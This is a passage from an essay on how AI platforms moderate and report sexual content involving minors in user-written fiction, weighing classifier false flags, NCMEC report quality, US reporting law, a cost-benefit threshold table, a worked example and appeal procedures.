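That is a strong argument for acting quickly, but a platform doesn't have to ban the account. It could stop the account from messaging minors while someone reviews the evidence. An innocent user would keep their photographs, customers and friends in the meantime, and might not notice the restriction.

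### Who bears the mistakes

Wrong flags probably affect some lawful writers more than others, because some use the cues more often. WRTV's *Columbus teacher wrongfully accused by Meta of child exploitation* reports another case involving a teacher, along with similar complaints the station obtained from the US Federal Trade Commission. The local television team 7 On Your Side Investigates interviewed a paediatric intensive-care nurse whose work includes speaking up for children who have been assaulted. Instagram had suspended her under the same rule.

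These examples are suggestive, but reporters choose striking cases, and a banned teacher is more newsworthy than most other banned users. Nobody seems to have measured whether sexual/minors classifiers flag survivors, educators or sexual minorities more often than other users. The best evidence is indirect. For example, Chance and Chang found that moderation models often misread reclaimed slurs, and I see no obvious reason they would do much better with family words.

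A defender of the low threshold might answer that abused children are more vulnerable than any of these groups, and that many survivors would themselves accept some wrong flags to protect a child. Platforms can't exempt people just because they say they are teachers, since offenders can say the same, and some offenders really are teachers.

I think this reply is a good reason to reject a blanket exemption, but it doesn't answer the rest of the objection. A company can still use the tests and retraining described earlier to reduce the errors that affect these groups. If that works, the company will flag fewer innocent people while making the same number of correct flags.

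### Too many weak reports

A false report also takes up police time that could have been spent on a child in danger. In *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford (2024) examine the reporting system through 66 interviews with police, prosecutors, defence lawyers, and staff of NCMEC and online platforms. They conclude that the CyberTipline leads to rescues and arrests but that many people believe it falls short of its potential.

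Officers have to handle a large volume of reports, and they can't always tell which to investigate first. Two reports can look almost identical, each showing that one person uploaded one illegal image, yet one investigation leads nowhere and the other uncovers a man who is abusing a child at home. Estimates of the share of reports that lead to an arrest in the United States range from 5% to 7.6%.

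Platforms make sorting reports harder when they leave out information or report things that aren't crimes. One officer told Grossman and colleagues that "a lot" of reports contain images of adults. Others concern widely shared memes that are technically illegal but that people pass on as jokes or in outrage. Each of these reports takes several minutes to close. At five minutes each, an officer would spend about two working weeks closing 1,000 of them.

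NCMEC's figures for 2025 show how uneven the quality is:

- More than 10% of reports from companies didn't include enough information to work out where the offence had happened. NCMEC can't send these to a local force.
- Amazon's AI division sent over 1.1 million reports about possible abuse material in training data, with no usable information about an offender or a victim.
- Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI chatbots, and xAI were among twelve companies for which more than half of the reports lacked a usable location.
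- Over 133,000 reports had some link to generative AI but didn't make clear how anyone had used it, according to NCMEC's *The work never stops*.

NCMEC says reports from Amazon's AI division and xAI improved significantly in early 2026, which suggests that at least some of these gaps were easy to fix.

The child-protection argument for sending many reports is stronger than a 5% arrest rate suggests, because reports that don't lead to an arrest aren't necessarily worthless. One officer estimated that in 2022, 3.8% of the reports in his state led to the rescue of a child or to help for a child who was being blackmailed. If nobody can tell in advance which reports are valuable, a platform that sends half as many may also lose half of the rescues.

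But that reasoning applies to reports that already contain good evidence of a crime, such as an illegal image. Reporting a romance that a classifier misread takes the same few minutes, but investigating it would help rescue a child only by luck.

Better reports would help even if the threshold stayed the same. In 2024, a platform reporting a chat to NCMEC could paste the conversation into an open field on the form or attach it as a file. If the platform attached a file without confirming that an employee had read it, NCMEC couldn't open it, and the police generally had to get a search warrant before opening it. A reviewer who reads the conversation before reporting it can therefore save investigators time as well as protect an innocent user.

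### When the law requires a report

American law encourages companies to report too much. Grossman and colleagues give the example of an explicit image of a 22-year-old who could pass for 17. A platform risks very little by reporting the image, but may break the law by not reporting it if the person turns out to be 17. According to the amendment notes in a recent copy of the U.S. Code, the maximum fine for a knowing and wilful failure to report is $850,000 for the largest services, rising to $1 million for a repeat failure. Federal law also protects companies from most lawsuits over the reports they make, with exceptions for misconduct such as recklessness.

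Over-reporting came up when New Mexico took Meta to trial in 2026. *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026) reports that state officials called many of Meta's tips "trash" and that Meta's head of child safety policy blamed federal law for the over-reporting. The New Mexico Department of Justice later announced a $942 million judgment against the company. The state's claims concerned Meta's design choices and deceptive statements, not its users' posts, but a judgment that large gives any company a reason to err on the side of caution.

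The legal duty is narrower than this caution suggests. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), a company must report "as soon as reasonably possible" after it gains actual knowledge of an apparent violation of one of the listed laws. It may also report violations that seem planned or imminent. The statute doesn't require companies to search for violations. It also doesn't define actual knowledge, so it leaves open whether a classifier's score is enough before anyone has read the text.

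For written material, the list of laws matters most.

| What the company finds | Does US law require a report? |
|---|---|
| An apparent abuse image of a real child | Yes |
| Messages in which an adult appears to entice a real child into illegal sexual activity | Yes, since 2024 |
| Messages that apparently arrange the sex trafficking of a child | Yes, since 2024 |
| A written story that sexualizes an invented child | Not for the story alone |
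| Consensual age play between adults | No |

The image offences that trigger the reporting duty involve "child pornography", which U.S. federal law defines as visual. Congress added enticement and trafficking to the list through the REPORT Act of 2024, and both can happen entirely in writing. Prosecutors can still charge someone over an obscene story, as in *Whorley*, but obscenity doesn't trigger the duty. An earlier version of the list, in the U.S. Code's *Reporting of child pornography by electronic communication service providers*, also included a law against obscene drawings of children, but the current list does not.

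Companies can report more than the law requires. OpenAI promises in its usage policy, according to a copy kept by ConductAtlas, to report apparent abuse material and "child endangerment", a term that could be read broadly. But OpenAI describes reporting users it bans over forbidden stories only when apparent abuse material is involved.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 CyberTipline reports for the first half of 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. The total isn't a count of offenders, since OpenAI may send several reports about one user or image, and it doesn't show how many reports began with flagged text. Other countries have their own reporting duties, so a company with users abroad can't rely on the American ones alone.

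### A scale of responses

OpenAI suggests that developers respond to a sexual/minors result by blocking the content, sending it to a human reviewer, acting against the account, or making repeated misuse harder. It recommends human review for high-confidence or high-severity signals, but otherwise leaves developers to decide how much evidence each response needs.

A simple calculation helps. Let *p* be the probability that a text breaks the rule, *c* the harm that a response does to an innocent author, and *b* the harm that it prevents if the text does break the rule. The response is worthwhile when

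*p* > *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*)

The table uses invented units of harm. The value of *b* is 100 for a story about fictional people and 10,000 when a real child may be in danger.

| Response | Harm to an innocent author (*c*) | Minimum *p* for a story | Minimum *p* if a real child may be in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to continue | 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Block one output | 5 | 5% | 0.05% |
| Human review | 25 | 20% | 0.25% |
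| Suspend the account | 100 | 50% | 1% |
| Report to the authorities | 900 | 90% | 8% |

The numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but the order is hard to dispute. A model that declines a request can explain why and suggest another direction. A separate classifier that blocks finished text usually leaves the user with an error message and nobody to ask. Human review lets a stranger read private writing, as happened with AI Dungeon. A user whose account is suspended can lose a business or years of photographs, and a report can start a criminal investigation whose effects an apology can't undo.

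People who favour a low threshold have their strongest case in the right-hand column. If there is an 8% chance that a conversation is an adult arranging to meet a child, waiting for near-certainty would be indefensible. But the harm of a false report should include the time it takes from other children's cases, which would raise the threshold above 8%.

For stories, the table probably overstates the benefit of the later steps. It gives every response the same benefit, but a suspension or report should be credited only with the harm it prevents beyond what the model already prevented by declining to write the scene, which is most of it.

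The low precision calculated earlier also matters here. By the table's standards, a flag with a 19% chance of being right would justify declining or blocking, fall just short of justifying human review, and come nowhere near justifying a suspension. (A score of 0.5 needn't mean a 50% chance, either, unless someone has checked the scores against real outcomes.)

The later steps also need a different kind of evidence. Declining a request requires judging the scene, but suspending a user requires evidence of what that person did, such as asking for the same forbidden scene again after several clear refusals. A report to the authorities should contain evidence of a possible crime or of a child in danger. A very high score for one paragraph is not enough by itself for either a suspension or a report.

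A company can set more than one threshold. In a letter about its video generator Sora, OpenAI described applying "much stricter thresholds" to sexual content when its system judged that the subject of a requested video was under 18. A company could also vary thresholds by consequence, with a low one for declining a request and much higher ones for anything that affects an account.

### Robin's story, one step at a time

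Suppose a user is writing a romance with a chatbot that allows sexual stories about adults. The text never gives the age of one character, Robin, who rents a room near a campus, calls a partner "Daddy" and has a Year 8 timetable pinned above the desk. The user now asks for a love scene.

The timetable could belong to a twelve-year-old pupil or a trainee teacher. The rented room makes the teacher more likely, and "Daddy" doesn't show which it is. The model shouldn't write the scene yet, but it can ask who Robin is. If the user explains that Robin is 24 and teaches Year 8, that supplies a missing fact and explains the desk, the room and the campus.

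Asking the same question about Bea would be useless. The text already gives her age as 22, and repeating it would not change the scene's portrayal of a small child. The Mastrosa ruling treated repeated statements of age in much the same way. Checking the user's age would not help either, because adults can also write about children. If Robin later begins to behave like Bea, the model should stop, whatever the user said earlier.

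A model can decline a request without assuming bad intent. The refusal "I won't write this as a love scene, because Robin comes across as a child here" gives a reason based on the text, and the user may be an innocent novelist who forgot to mention Robin's teaching job. The model should also avoid hinting at a report that nobody intends to make, since a frightened user may abandon a lawful story or stop asking for help.

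If the model continues the story and a separate classifier flags the result, the developer can withhold that passage and leave the rest alone. One flag on a text like this doesn't justify having a person read everything the user wrote that evening. Several flags might, particularly if the user keeps removing the details that make Robin an adult. The reviewer would then need the earlier chapters, which may contain evidence that Robin is an adult, such as a scene of Robin marking homework.

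Suppose the reviewer instead finds that the user said Robin was twelve, was refused, and tried five more times to get the same scene. This is evidence about the user's conduct, and a suspension is reasonable. US law still wouldn't require a report about the story alone.

If the user wrote that Robin was a real pupil and described trying to persuade the child to meet for sex, the company should send the case to a trained reviewer at once. It need not wait for five refusals or a suspension. It should report the case if the messages show apparent enticement. OpenAI advises developers to contact the emergency services when a child faces immediate harm.

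### Appeals and the people who read

Ryan's appeal went to a human moderator, who apparently repeated the original mistake. A second review helps little if the reviewer sees the same extract and the same alarming label. Appeals should go to a new reviewer who has the user's explanation and enough of the text to judge the character's age.

Users who appeal also need to know which passage was flagged. A company can tell them without revealing how its classifier works, which could help offenders avoid detection. It should also set itself a deadline for answering appeals. CTV News' *Albertans among users frustrated over suspended Instagram accounts* quotes a Calgary musician who was still waiting for a reply about 130 days after he appealed against a child-exploitation flag. If a company has already reported a user to NCMEC and the user's appeal succeeds, it should tell NCMEC. OpenAI already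 sends supplementary reports when it has more information about very serious cases, so a way to send corrections exists.

A reviewer who reads less of a flagged text intrudes less on the author's privacy but is more likely to mistake a teacher for a pupil. A sensible compromise is to start with the flagged passage and open more of the text only if the answer isn't clear. The company should also hide the author's name until someone has to decide what to do about the account.

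A low threshold also burdens reviewers. An NGO employee told Grossman and colleagues about a company that ran image matching across its platform for 90 minutes and found enough apparent matches, many of them false, to keep its small team busy for eight months. Platforms can offer reviewers counselling, rotate them to other work, and show disturbing images in black and white. That last measure doesn't work for text, so shorter shifts and fewer needless flags matter even more for people who review written descriptions of abuse.
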